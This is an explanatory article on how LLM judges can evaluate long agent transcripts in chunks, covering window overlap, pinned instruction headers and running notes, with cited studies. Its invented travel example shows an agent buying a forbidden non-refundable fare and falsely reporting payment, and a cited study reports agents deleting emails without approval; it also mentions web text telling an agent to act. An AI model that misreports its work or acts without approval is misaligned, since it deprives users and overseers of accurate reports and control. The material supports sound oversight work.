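Conflicting verdicts are harder to resolve. With an overlap of five, three windows contain part of the hotel booking. The judge for window 11–20 may report an incomplete booking, the judge for window 16–25 an unpaid hotel, and the judge for window 21–30 an unpaid order for something unknown. The overlap has worked, since the second judge has both the call and its result. But the developer still needs a rule for combining the three reports.

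If the judge returns probabilities, the software can average them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward General Semantic Chunking*, trained a small language model to estimate the probability of a change of topic at each gap between sentences. They split documents longer than the model's limit of about 13,000 tokens into windows that overlap by about 10%, and averaged the two probabilities wherever two windows covered the same gap. Averaging is meant to steady predictions near the edge of a window, where the model lacks context on one side. Most of their documents fit into one window, so the model's overall scores are weak evidence of how well the averaging works.

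Averaging would suit decision models such as Jev, but it gives a badly informed judge the same weight as a well-informed one. If the judge of window 16–25 put the chance that the hotel is unpaid at 90%, and the judge of window 11–20, which didn't include the result, put it at 50%, the average would be 70%. A weighted average that gives less weight to predictions about turns near a window's edge would probably do better.

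For a judge that lists errors, the natural choice is a union, which keeps every error that any judge reports. Bi, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Fragment Retrieval in Multi-modal Long-form Dialogues*, combine search results in much this way. Their system divides long chats into fragments by topic and selects those most similar to a user's query. A model lists the relevant turns in each selected fragment. The system then pools the lists from the same chat, sorts them by position, and merges spans that overlap or touch. The fragments themselves don't overlap, but the same procedure would remove duplicates from overlapping windows.

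A developer who adapts it for a judge should not merge spans that touch without overlapping, because errors at turns 46 and 47 may be separate. The developer must also number turns from the start of the transcript, as Inspect Scout does, or the software can't match findings from different windows.

A union also keeps every false alarm. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags 5% of faultless windows, that its mistakes are independent, and that one flag fails the run. A faultless 60-turn run would then fail 26% of the time with six windows, 34% with eight and 74% with 26. The judge probably repeats some mistakes across overlapping windows, so the real increase should be smaller. But adding overlap under this rule should still produce more false alarms, and a developer may need to require stronger evidence for each flag.

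Another remedy is to assign each turn to one window and discard what other judges report about it. The best choice is usually the window in which the turn is furthest from an edge. With an overlap of two, turn 17 would belong to window 9–18 and turn 18 to window 17–26, so each has at least one neighbouring turn on either side. With an overlap of five, turns 20 and 21 would both belong to window 16–25, which contains the complete hotel booking. This removes the conflict without averaging or voting. When the evidence for an error spans several turns, the software can assign the error to the window assigned the turn where the agent acted.

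The prompt can also present the shared turns as read-only context and ask for verdicts on the new turns alone. The judge of window 17–26 would read turns 17 and 18 but grade only turns 19 to 26. FRAME, the meeting summarizer, similarly gives the model access to the previous chunk. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning* (Ravi, David and colleagues, 2025) uses an extreme version of this approach to identify which earlier remark, if any, each remark in a group conversation responds to. The window moves forward one remark at a time, and the model labels only the last remark in it. The other remarks are context and carry the labels the model has already given them, which keeps the labelling consistent but could also let one mistake lead to another.

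In agent transcripts, including only earlier turns as context can leave a judge grading a tool call without its result. If the agent calls a tool at turn 18 and the result arrives at turn 19, the judge of window 9–18 sees only the call. The judge of window 17–26 sees both but is instructed not to grade turn 18. The developer can prevent this by ending the graded part of each window at a safe cut point, or by also adding a few turns of context after it.

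For verdicts on individual turns, single ownership or read-only context seems the better default, because both produce one verdict per turn. Ownership is easier to enforce because the software applies it after the judge answers, whereas a judge may ignore an instruction to leave some turns ungraded. Developers can use both by telling the judge not to grade context turns and then dropping any findings it still returns about them.

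### Agreement between overlapping windows

When two judges agree about a turn that appears in both their windows, their agreement adds little, because they rely on the same text and may lack the same later context. In the invented transcript, windows 25–34 and 33–42 both include turn 33, where the agent reserves the train seat, but neither includes turn 44, where it cancels the seat. Both judges could therefore wrongly report that the seat is still booked. If the same model judges both windows, it may also misread the same sentence twice.

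Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured what happens when researchers count overlapping windows as independent evidence. The windows came from motion-sensor recordings, which programs use to recognize physical activities such as walking, but they overlap in the same way as transcript windows.

In simulations of two classifiers with the same true accuracy, any significant difference was a false positive. A sound test at the usual threshold would have a false positive rate of about 5%. The test that treated windows as independent had a rate of 5.4% with no overlap, 8.5% with 50% overlap and 16.9% with 75%. Correcting for the correlation between nearby windows lowered the rate at 75% overlap to 7.2%.

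Shi and colleagues also examined real recordings from two datasets, one with 51 people and one with 22. An overlap of 75% produced almost four times as many test windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information, measured by the drop in the comparison's uncertainty. The proper confidence intervals were 1.22 to 1.66 times as wide as those that assumed independence. Because this ratio varied so much, they warn against a universal correction such as dividing the number of windows by four.

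Two shared turns out of 10 is an overlap of only 20%, so the shared text should distort a judge's statistics less than this. But windows from one run are also related because they come from the same agent working on the same task, and another of Shi and colleagues' simulations suggests that this kind of connection can matter far more. The simulation tested which classifier would work better for a new person. Treating windows as independent gave 72.4% false positives, correcting for dependence between nearby windows gave 66.2%, and treating each person as one observation gave 5.5%.

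In an evaluation of judges, each run corresponds to a person. A developer who compares two judges on 50 runs of eight windows each has 400 pairs of verdicts, but should calculate the uncertainty from the 50 runs.

### Measurements of window size and overlap

Ravi and colleagues tested three window lengths on 12 transcripts of small groups talking with an AI agent, averaging 197 remarks each. They compared the model's links between remarks with those of human annotators, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4.1 scored 0.675 with windows of 10 remarks, 0.652 with 20 and 0.667 with 30. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since scores varied by about 0.17 to 0.19 from one transcript to another. The window advanced one remark at a time, so the model read most remarks about 10 times with the shortest windows and about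 30 times with the longest, but the extra reading did not improve agreement.

Much of this result is due to the short distance between linked remarks, which averaged 1.28 turns and never exceeded 13. A window of 10 therefore already contained most of the remarks that the model needed. The experiment supports using short windows for short links, but it doesn't show whether they would work for a link as long as the one from turn 2 to turn 47.

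The same model scored only about 0.10 when it labelled a whole transcript at once. The amount of text may not explain all of the gap, because the whole-transcript prompt also asked for around 200 labels in one answer, while the prompt for each window asked for one label and supplied the earlier ones. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.403 with the whole transcript and 0.415 with windows of 20.

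A second task in the same study suggests another way to get the benefit. GPT-4.1 had to decide whether each remark invited a response from others.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Whole transcript | Windows of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks only | 0.050 | 0.600 |
| Remarks and a model's labels for the links between them | 0.633 | 0.640 |

Windows did far better than the whole transcript when the model had no labels showing which remarks belong together. With the labels, the whole transcript did almost as well, even though the model again had to produce all its answers at once. The labels therefore helped about as much as splitting the text. All these figures come from a dozen conversations and older models, so the gap might be much smaller with a current judge.

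Research on retrieval provides a more direct test of overlap. In *NitiBench*, Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering system for Thai law and measured how well different chunks covered the sections of the legal codes. Raising the overlap from 50 to 200 characters reduced the share of uncovered sections only from 30.3% to 28.3%. The share of failed chunks rose slightly, from 65.4% to 65.7%, although the paper's text describes it as falling. Raising the chunk size from 212 to 600 characters had a much larger effect, cutting the share of uncovered sections from 48.7% to 13%.

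A likely explanation is that many legal sections were longer than a whole chunk, and no overlap can make such a section fit. For a later analysis, Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose chunks of 553 characters with an overlap of 50, the smallest they had tried.

Neither study shows how overlap affects a judge's accuracy. In the experiment by Ravi and colleagues, the overlap grew with the window, from nine remarks to 19 and then 29, so any difference in the results could come from either. The *NitiBench* figures describe how chunks cover a text, not how accurately a model judges it. With 10-turn windows, an overlap of two turns adds about a quarter to the amount of text the judge reads and keeps every three-turn exchange whole in at least one window, so it is a reasonable starting point. A developer who wants an overlap of five turns or more should first compare the verdicts with those from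 a smaller overlap, keeping the window length, the prompt and the rule for combining verdicts the same.

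## Repeating the original instructions in every chunk

A pinned header is text that the splitting software repeats unchanged at the top of every chunk. It can include early instructions that overlap can't carry into later chunks. For example, if a user asks at turn 2 for refundable bookings only, and the header above turns 41 to 50 includes that request, the judge has the information it needs to fail a nonrefundable purchase at turn 47.

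The header helps less at turn 59 because the opening instructions contain no tool state. The judge still couldn't see that the fare is non-refundable or that the hotel is unpaid.

### What belongs in the header

Four kinds of text are worth pinning:

- The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the agent, may contain rules that the user never mentions, such as a spending limit.
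- The user's task tells the judge what the agent was trying to achieve. VitaBench, for example, puts the full user instruction in every window.
- Tool descriptions help the judge recognize a wrong tool or a wrong argument.
- The judging criteria hold the judges of different chunks to the same standard.

The software should copy these texts word for word, because a paraphrase can change what counts as a violation. The paraphrase "The user prefers flexible bookings" turns a requirement into a preference, and a judge might then excuse the purchase at turn 47 because the fare was cheap. Copying also doesn't require a model, so it can't introduce a model's mistakes.

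Very long headers may be less effective. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test of how well agents follow instructions, found that models almost never followed every instruction when the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. The number of requirements is probably part of the cause. In *ComplexIF* (2026), models kept track of constraints over four to ten turns, but each added constraint lowered the share of tasks they passed.

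A judge can avoid some of this difficulty by checking one constraint at a time, as Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) do in *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations. To test their judge, GPT-oss-120B, they gave it a constraint and a single answer that another model had written to follow or break it. The judge caught 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the compliant answers, so its main fault was false alarms. But the constraints concerned style and format, which are easier to check than an agent's bookings.

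### Evidence from reminders

Most tests of repeated instructions measure models that carry out the instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a formatting rule along with other work. The models followed the rule 67% to 88% of the time when it was part of a longer request, and 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt stated it separately at the top and ended with a reminder to follow it. The second prompt also left out the writing task that originally came with the rule, so the reminder may not explain all of the improvement.

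This suggests adding one line below each chunk that tells the judge to check the agent's actions against the header, but it doesn't justify repeating everything twice. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that rules lose influence as a conversation grows, but that repeating the whole system prompt every few turns wastes tokens on rules the agent doesn't currently need. The coding agent it describes uses short reminders instead.

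Giving the instructions only once may be unreliable, even when a developer sends all the chunks in a single conversation. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep a count over 200 steps while irrelevant text interrupted it. After the model's first mistake, a single exact reminder kept the count right until the end in only 4 of 15 runs.

### What the header costs

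Let T be the length of the transcript in tokens, B the token budget for each chunk and h the length of the header. Without overlap,

number of chunks = ⌈T / (B − h)⌉

and the judge reads h extra tokens in each one. Take a software repair of 110,000 tokens, a budget of 14,000 and a header of 3,000. Each chunk has room for 11,000 tokens of transcript, so there are 10 chunks, and the header adds 30,000 tokens of reading. Without a header, eight chunks would do. Doubling the header to 6,000 tokens raises the number of chunks to 14 and the extra reading to 84,000 tokens, because a longer header also leaves less room for the transcript.

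Prompt caching removes most of the cost of repeating the instructions. The model provider stores the processed opening of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reusing it costs 0.1 times that price on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.05 times on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The table applies these prices to the 3,000-token header in 10,000 transcripts of 10 chunks each.

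| Judge | Header without caching | Header with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $30 | $6.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $600 | $102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,200 | $204 |

These savings depend on how the developer builds and sends the prompts. Anthropic notes that the cached text must be identical every time. It must also come first, so a label such as "chunk 3 of 10" belongs below the header. On these three models, the cached text must be at least 512 tokens long. The stored header becomes available only once the first response has started, so a developer who sends all 10 chunks at once could pay the higher storage price 10 times. Waiting for the first response to start before sending the rest avoids this.

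Caching doesn't shorten the prompt. The header takes up the same room in every chunk, and the judge still has to read it.

### Scout's message filter

A judging tool can remove the instructions before the judge sees them. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, Inspect Scout's scanner excludes system messages by default and keeps everything else. Scout's function for preparing transcripts in custom scanners has the same default. If the system prompt tells a travel agent to ask before spending more than €500, and no other message mentions the limit, the judge won't see the rule in any segment. The judge could easily pass a €700 booking that the agent made without asking.

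The default is reasonable for questions like whether the agent refused a request, but poor for checking whether the agent followed its rules. The developer can change the default by setting `exclude_system` to false.

That only partly solves the problem for a long transcript. The system prompt then becomes an ordinary message at the start, so it appears only in the first segment. The user's request at turn 2, which the filter never removes, also appears only there. To show either text to every judge, the developer has to put it in the part of the prompt that Scout repeats. Scout accepts custom templates with extra variables, or a function that writes the question from the transcript. Such a function could copy both texts into the question for every segment.

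Scout's own caching would not make this header cheaper. Meridian Labs added it in April 2026 for developers who ask several questions about the same transcript. The cached block contains the transcript text as well as the opening instructions, so it changes from segment to segment. Caching is more useful for checking one constraint at a time, because each question about a segment can reuse the same stored text.

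### Giving the judge everything the agent had

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of judges' criticisms of agents, with human verdicts on whether each criticism was right. Its method needs no separate header, because for every step the judge receives the information the agent had when it took that step, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the list of tools, but nothing that happened afterwards.

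A judge of turn 47 would therefore see the user's request at turn 2 in its original words, along with anything else the user said before turn 47. This is also fair, because the judge can't penalize the agent for ignoring information that hadn't arrived yet. But if compaction had removed the request from the agent's input, the judge wouldn't see it either.

The drawback is length, because the judge has to read 58 earlier turns to judge the closing message at turn 59. If 30 of the 60 turns are the agent's, judging each of those 30 this way means reading about 900 turns in total, compared with 74 for windows of 10 with an overlap of two. Caching reduces the computation for the repeated text, since each prompt begins with the previous one, but the prompts for late turns can still be too long for the judge.

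Having all the earlier context didn't make the judges reliable. Human annotators rejected 16% of the errors that GPT-OSS-120B flagged at high reasoning effort and 41% of those it flagged at low effort, although it had the same kind of information in both cases. The annotators reviewed only the steps a judge had flagged, so *Counsel* can't show how many violations the judges missed.

### Constraints that change during the conversation

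A header that contains only the opening instructions can become outdated if the user later changes them. Suppose the user in the invented transcript writes at turn 40 that non-refundable fares under €60 are fine, and the fare bought at turn 47 costs €45. A judge with only the original request would fail a purchase that the user had allowed. If the user wrote the same message at turn 50 instead, the purchase would still have broken the instruction that applied at turn 47. So the judge needs to know when each version of an instruction applied.

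Two papers on answering models, *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) and *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), describe a way to record changes to a user's instructions. The model's constraints are kept in a list, and the user can add, amend or withdraw them. A withdrawn constraint leaves a "tombstone", a record that it once applied but no longer does.

Their results differ on whether the model should see the tombstones. Zhu found that an eight-billion-parameter model still followed a withdrawn coding requirement in 13.5% of its answers. Adding a sentence saying the user had withdrawn it reduced this to 8.7%. A fresh specification containing only the current requirements reduced it to zero in 378 answers, although 6% of the answers were then too badly formatted to check. Varshney and Yadav tested a different model of the same size. It followed 14.8% of the withdrawn rules when given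 a list of the current ones, and 38% when the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading.

A small judge might make a similar mistake and penalise an agent for breaking a rule that the user had withdrawn. In both studies the model did best with only the current rules, so the header should normally list the rules in force during the chunk. If a rule changes within the chunk, the header should give both versions and the turn where the rule changed. This may be unnecessary for stronger judges, since the two stronger models Zhu tested never followed a withdrawn requirement in about 600 answers each.

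### A first pass to find the constraints

A developer can build these headers by running a first pass over the transcript before any judging starts:

1. Collect the system prompt, every user message, and the agent's message just before each user message. A reply such as "yes, go ahead" makes no sense without the agent's question.
2. Ask a model to list every constraint with its exact words, turn number and source.
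3. Ask the model which later messages amend or withdraw a constraint, and record the turn of each change.
4. Have software check that the quoted words appear at the stated turn, and remove any that don't.
5. Give each chunk the fixed header, followed by the constraints that apply to its turns.

For the version in which the user relaxes the condition at turn 40, the record would look like this:

| Constraint | Source | In force |
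|---|---|---|
| Refundable bookings only | User, turn 2 | Turns 2 to 39 |
| Refundable bookings only, except fares under €60 | User, turn 40 | From turn 40 |

In the original transcript, the first constraint would apply until the end. The source of an instruction matters because other text can look like one. If a web page contains text telling the agent to book immediately, that text is part of a tool result, not a requirement from the user.

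The first pass can often read all the relevant messages together. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* reports a breakdown in which system and user messages made up about 9% of the tokens. At that rate, they would take up about 10,000 tokens of a 110,000-token transcript. If the judge handles long prompts well, a developer could pin all of these messages in full instead of relying on a model to find the constraints.

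A weak model can be very bad at extracting constraints. When Varshney and Yadav asked Llama 3.1 8B to keep its own list of constraints, without training it for the task, the list exactly matched the correct one only 0.3% of the time. The model left out rules, invented others and never recorded when a rule was withdrawn. Training raised the match rate to 92% on familiar kinds of constraint, but only to 51% on a test that included new kinds. Requiring an exact match is strict, and a current large model should do much better. But those rules were about format, and constraints on content may be harder to extract. Canaverde and colleagues left content constraints out of their benchmark partly for that reason.

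If the first pass misses the request at turn 2, every later header lacks it, and the judge of turns 41 to 50 passes the purchase, just as it would without a header. Pinning the system prompt doesn't help, because the refund condition appears only in the user's message. A missed amendment instead produces false alarms. These are easier to discover, because anyone who investigates the flagged purchase can find the user's later message, whereas a missed constraint raises no flag to investigate.

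The first pass should therefore include doubtful constraints. A developer can run it twice and keep every constraint that either run finds. Each judge can also report any instruction in its chunk that is missing from the header. The judge of turns 1 to 10 would then report the refund condition, and the software could add it to the header and rerun the judges on the later chunks.

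## Passing written notes from one chunk to the next

Running notes can carry tool state that a pinned header can't, such as the fact that the hotel is still unpaid at turn 59. The judge of each chunk writes a short account of the run so far, and the software places it above the next chunk.

### The recurrence in STITCH

STITCH, the batch assessment system whose cut rule appears above, works this way. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* defines each step as

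(S_k, m_k) = f(B_k, m_{k−1}), with m_0 empty

Here f is the judge, B_k is the current chunk and m_{k−1} is the judge's notes from the previous chunk. The judge returns new notes, m_k, and a list of scored segments, S_k. Each segment covers one sub-task and lists its first and last steps, a summary, and a score from 1 to 10 for the agent's reasoning and efficiency. After the last chunk, another model call reads all the segments and assesses the whole run, including whether the agent finished the task or got stuck in a loop.

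The new notes replace the old ones, so a fact from the first chunk reaches the sixth only if every judge in between copies it. The final call receives the segments but not the notes. A fact that appears only in the notes therefore can't directly affect the overall assessment.

STITCH's cut rule divided the invented transcript into six chunks. The table shows two sets of notes that the first five judges might write.

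| Chunk | Notes that keep both facts | Notes that lose them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | User wants refundable bookings only. | Agent is planning the user's trip. |
| 11–21 | Refundable only. Hotel created, unpaid. | Planning continues. Hotel booked. |
| 22–31 | Refundable only. Hotel unpaid. | Hotel booked. |
| 32–41 | Refundable only. Hotel unpaid. Train seat reserved. | Hotel and train booked. |
| 42–51 | Refundable only. Hotel unpaid. Train seat cancelled. Non-refundable fare bought at turn 47. | Hotel booked. Train seat cancelled. New fare bought. |

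With the first set of notes, the judge of turns 42 to 51 can mark the purchase as a failure, and the judge of turns 52 to 60 can see that the closing message is false about both payment and refunds. With the second set, both judges would probably pass their chunks.

The first two judges caused most of the damage in the second set. One left out the refund condition, treating it as background, and the other shortened "created, unpaid" to "booked". The later judges could not notice either mistake. A pinned header would have made up for the first mistake but not the second.

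### STITCH's training results

The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, before and after training on the data STITCH selected. Rejection sampling is a simpler method that trains a model on its successful runs.

| Model | Before training | Rejection sampling | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.6 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
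| GLM-4.5-Air | 42.2 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 |

The smallest model gained most, and the team behind STITCH does not consider the gains of the two largest highly significant.

These figures measure the effect of a whole filtering pipeline. First, a statistical model discards runs with unpromising features, such as a low rate of successful tool calls. Judges then score segments of the remaining runs, and training uses only the agent's tokens that they rate highly. The comparison includes no version of STITCH without notes, so the nine-point advantage over rejection sampling on Qwen3-Coder-30B could come from any part of the pipeline. The advantage also doesn't show that the notes were accurate, because a filter can discard bad runs even if its judges' notes omit half the user's conditions.

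### How losses compound

Let p be the probability that a fact survives one write. If the writes are independent, the fact survives n of them with probability pⁿ. The refund condition appears in the first chunk, so it has to survive five writes to reach the sixth judge.

| Writes | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 9 | 63% | 91% |

The last row applies to a transcript of 10 chunks, such as the 110,000-token software repair used to calculate the cost of a header.

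A judge often needs several facts at once. In the trip example, the hotel's status has to survive four writes to reach the last judge, and the fare's condition has to survive one. If each fact has a 0.95 chance of surviving each write, the last judge gets both of these facts and the refund condition only 60% of the time.

In practice, losses from successive summaries don't appear to be independent. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that summarised their own history whenever it grew too long. On one benchmark, the first user message gave three rules against cheating: no copying of the reference program, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If each summary had independently kept two thirds of the remaining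 rules, fewer than 2% would have survived ten summaries, but about a third did.

The first write was therefore by far the worst. Going from two rules to one over the next nine summaries means that about 93% of rules survived each write. That estimate is rough, because the models differed a lot and the runs that reached a tenth summary may not be typical. But it makes sense that a rule is safer once it is in the notes, where it is one line among a few instead of one sentence among thousands. So developers should put the most effort into the first write, for example by asking two models for notes on each new chunk and merging the results.

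### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction, which also replaces a long history with a summary, is the best-studied technique similar to running notes. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for the user's approval before acting. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the approval requirement. When the user repeated the requirement in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

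Wang and colleagues then placed 15 such conditions in 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens for each of three kinds of task. On average, 17% of the conditions survived compaction. The rate depended heavily on the type of history. GPT-5.4-mini, which worked on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% of the conditions in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst.

On one set of agent runs, retention also depended on length, reaching about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and falling as histories grew. Shorter chunks should therefore make the first write of each condition more reliable, but they also require more rewrites. If every write kept a condition 90% of the time, the condition would survive nine writes only 39% of the time.

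Summaries also drop some kinds of instruction more often than others. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, around six times more often than descriptions of what to build. "Refundable bookings only" is an instruction of the first kind, and a summary can describe the whole trip accurately without it.

These studies may overstate the problem for judges. Agents are usually prompted to keep whatever they need to continue their task when they compact a transcript, whereas a judge can be prompted to record every condition the user set. However, when Wang and colleagues used a prompt aimed at such conditions, retention rose but stayed below 40% on ordinary chat histories. A separate extractor that listed the conditions and appended them to the summary kept 90.3%.

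*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect with a much simpler method. A general text compressor preserved 55% of constraints when it halved the text and 2% when it cut it to a tenth. Pattern-matching software that found the constraints and put them back raised these figures to 83% and 60%. Constraints therefore belong in the pinned header, where no judge can rewrite them, which leaves the notes mainly for tool state.

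### Choosing what to keep too early

The model writing a note has to select the details that matter before it has read the later turns. At turn 21, "unpaid" looks like a normal stage of a booking, and it becomes evidence of a false statement only at turn 59.

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) measured how much accuracy systems that answer questions about long conversations lose by deciding early what to keep. One version stored pieces of the conversation word for word, and the other stored facts, decisions and events that a model had extracted in batches of 40 turns. Both used the same search method, answering model and grader. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly on two benchmarks.

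| What the system stored | LoCoMo (699 questions) | LongMemEval-S (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim pieces | 43.9 | 67.4 |
| Extracted records | 28.0 | 45.4 |
| Both | 42.5 | 64.6 |
| Rolling summary and the last five turns | 5.7 | Not tested |

The amount of text given to the answering model explains little of the gap, since raising the number of extracted records in the prompt from 15 to 60 added only 1.2 points on LoCoMo. The wording seems to matter. In one of An's examples, a summary reduces a request to use type hints everywhere in some code to a preference for type hints. Without the word "everywhere", a reader of the summary can't identify a violation.

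The rolling summary, which most resembles STITCH's notes, had a worryingly low score, but LoCoMo's questions are about small personal details that a judge would rarely need, and the system couldn't look anything up in the original conversation. In another of An's tests, each planted fact matched a category that the extractor was looking for. The extracted records gave the exact answer 93% of the time, compared with 14% for a rolling summary. The records had a further advantage because each included a short quotation from the source.

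A judge's notes probably fall between these cases. The judging criteria show roughly what to look for (payments, refund conditions, failed calls) but not which booking will matter. For free-text notes, a sensible rule is to record every action that changes something outside the conversation, along with its exact result, even if nothing seems wrong. The next section covers notes with a fixed list of criteria.

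One drawback of verbatim text in An's study was that the system correctly declined only 6.5% of the 446 LoCoMo questions that had no answer, compared with 15% when it used extracted records. A judge given plenty of original text might similarly treat a loosely related turn as proof.

### Wrong notes and early verdicts

Repeated rewriting can also change what a note says. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked stored facts through repeated rewriting and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or complete. In the trip example, "the agent still has to pay for the hotel" could become "hotel payment in progress" and then "hotel paid". Each change is small, but the final note supports the agent's false claim.

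The same study gave three models a correct, distorted or missing memory and asked questions that depended on it. Compared with a correct memory, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one by 93 to 99.5. For a judge, a distorted note may be worse than a missing one. A strict judge can report that the agent's claim of payment has no support if the notes don't mention it, but a false note of "hotel paid" gives even a strict judge a reason to accept the claim.

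More rewriting does not reliably correct such errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gave agents full control over notes on lessons from earlier tasks. With all four models tested, accuracy rose above the level without notes, then declined. By step 400, one model was back where it had started and another was below that. Rewriting a few booking facts five times is a much milder test, so this result matters mainly for very long transcripts.

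Verdicts in the notes can also mislead later judges. If the judge of turns 11 to 21 writes "the agent is handling the bookings carefully", a later judge may give the agent the benefit of the doubt at turn 47. Negative verdicts can mislead too, because agents often correct their own mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 non-decisive errors in failed runs and found that the agents later repaired 62% of them. A note that records "error at turn 12" is therefore likely to be out of date by the end of the run.

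One airline run in the same paper shows how an early verdict could distract a later judge from the decisive error. At step 13, the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offered to upgrade one flight of a reservation, although the airline required the same cabin class on every flight. That offer led to a series of failed payments, and the human annotators chose it as the decisive error. If notes written after step 13 had already blamed the missing fee, a later judge could easily have treated the failed payments as part of the same problem.

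No study cited here measures how strongly a verdict in the notes influences later judges, but Raj and colleagues found that judges can settle on a culprit too soon, which suggests that the effect is real. Verdicts are easy to keep out of the notes because the software can store them separately, as STITCH does with its scores. The notes should record facts, such as "fare bought at turn 47, non-refundable", and the final judge should assign blame.

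### The cost in time

Each judge has to wait for the notes from the previous one, so the software can't judge the chunks of one transcript in parallel. If a call takes 20 seconds, six chunks take two minutes instead of 20 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a large batch, because the software can process many transcripts at once. It matters more when a judge has to approve an agent's work before a customer sees it.

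A failed call also holds up everything after it, and a corrected note means rerunning every later chunk.

Developers can avoid most of the delay by separating note-taking from judging. In the first round, a model writes notes on every chunk in parallel, using only that chunk and the header. In the second, each judge receives its chunk and the notes on all earlier ones. Judging the trip transcript then takes two rounds, or about 40 seconds, but requires twice as many calls. The first-round notes will sometimes be less clear, because turns 42 to 51, for example, don't identify the train seat the agent is cancelling. Including turn numbers and booking references in the notes solves most of this problem.

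### Adding notes instead of rewriting them

With append-only notes, each judge adds lines and the software copies the old ones unchanged, so a fact can be lost only when it is first written down. At p = 0.95, the refund condition reaches the sixth judge 95% of the time instead of 77%, and adding more chunks doesn't lower that figure.

The notes grow only a little. If every chunk adds 300 tokens, the judge of the tenth chunk reads 2,700 tokens of notes, and all 10 judges together read 13,500, less than half of the 30,000 that a 3,000-token header adds over the same chunks.

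*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb uses append-only notes to help its customer-support staff. At every new message or call, a model receives the full conversation and the existing notes, and writes only what is new, if anything. A second model can then remove trivial lines.

The Airbnb team tested this on 1,200 real conversations. GPT-4o graded the notes on completeness (whether they cover the customer's problem, the solutions and any promises) and truthfulness (whether they are accurate).

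| Method | Completeness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only notes | 0.901 | 0.998 |
| Append-only notes, trivial lines removed | 0.868 | 0.996 |
| Summaries of 200-word chunks | 0.868 | 0.964 |
| Summaries of 500-word chunks | 0.871 | 0.976 |

Append-only notes did best on both measures. Removing supposedly trivial lines shortened them by about a quarter but eliminated their advantage in completeness. This is another case of deciding too early what matters, so a judge's notes should probably not be filtered this way.

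The experiment does not isolate the benefit of adding to notes over rewriting them. Airbnb's model reread the entire conversation every time, so it could recover anything its notes lacked, whereas a judge that reads in chunks can't. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the same trade-off for agents: later steps lose any information that a summary discards, but working from the full history each time takes a lot of compute.

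Append-only notes also keep facts that are no longer true. After turn 44, the trip's notes contain both "train seat reserved" and "train seat cancelled". Turn numbers show which came later, and the prompt should tell the judge to use the later line. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), an archived guide to summarizing support conversations, recommends marking replaced information as "Superseded" and uncertain facts as "UNVERIFIED". Both labels would suit a judge's notes, especially "UNVERIFIED" for a call without a result, which a summary might otherwise report as a success.

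### Quotations and turn numbers

Each line of the notes can also point back to its source. For the trip, the last judge would receive:

- Turn 2, user: "refundable bookings only".
- Turns 20–21, hotel tool: "created, unpaid". No payment through turn 51.
- Turn 33, train tool: refundable seat reserved. Superseded at turn 44 (cancelled).
- Turn 47, fare tool: non-refundable fare bought.

As with the constraints in the header, quoting preserves the exact wording and lets the software check each line against the transcript. The software can't check "no payment through turn 51" this way, because no turn contains it. Each judge has to extend the statement after reading its own chunk, so this part of the note still depends on a chain of judges.

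Turn numbers also let a judge go back to the original transcript. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a memory system that links each lesson to the run it came from, so that an agent can recover missing details and reconsider the lesson. The paper notes that a link does not make a lesson correct. The link also helps only if the agent follows it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and gave the agent its location, scores did not improve, and one model did worse. It is safer for the software to fetch the turns cited in a judge's notes and place them in the prompt. In the trip example, those turns would include the hotel call and its result.

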